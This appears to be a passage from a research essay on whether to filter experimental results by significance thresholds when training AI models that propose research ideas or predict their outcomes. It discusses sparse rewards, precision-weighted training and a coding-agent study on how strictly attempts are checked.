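A fixed threshold favours volatile ideas, but scaling it to each family's noise can favour steady ones instead. In the earlier example of equally good steady and volatile families, a test at the 5 percent significance level passes 26 percent of the steady ideas and 9 percent of the volatile ones. A model that imitates those successes will propose steady ideas almost three times as often as volatile ones.

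In reinforcement learning, a threshold can leave the learner with nothing to learn from. If ideas average zero effect and results below 3.3 points earn no reward, all sixteen ideas in a batch go unrewarded 31 percent of the time. If ideas average a one-point loss and the threshold is 4 points, that happens 82 percent of the time. Rewarding the measured gain itself avoids batches with no reward, and luck still averages out over time if every run has fresh noise.

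An outcome predictor therefore usually works better when trained on every result, with each weighted by how precisely the lab measured it. The lab can still use a strict threshold to decide which changes enter its code, because rejecting a change doesn't require deleting its result. Filtering is easier to justify when records of the failures are already lost, or when the results come from broken code or a faulty grader.

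*SERA* offers some indirect evidence that strict filtering may not be worthwhile. Shen and colleagues trained coding agents on a stronger model's attempts at programming tasks and varied how strictly they checked those attempts. Stricter checks made little difference to the trained agents. But an agent can still learn how to search and edit code from an attempt with a wrong answer, whereas a predictor trained on an inflated gain learns a wrong number.
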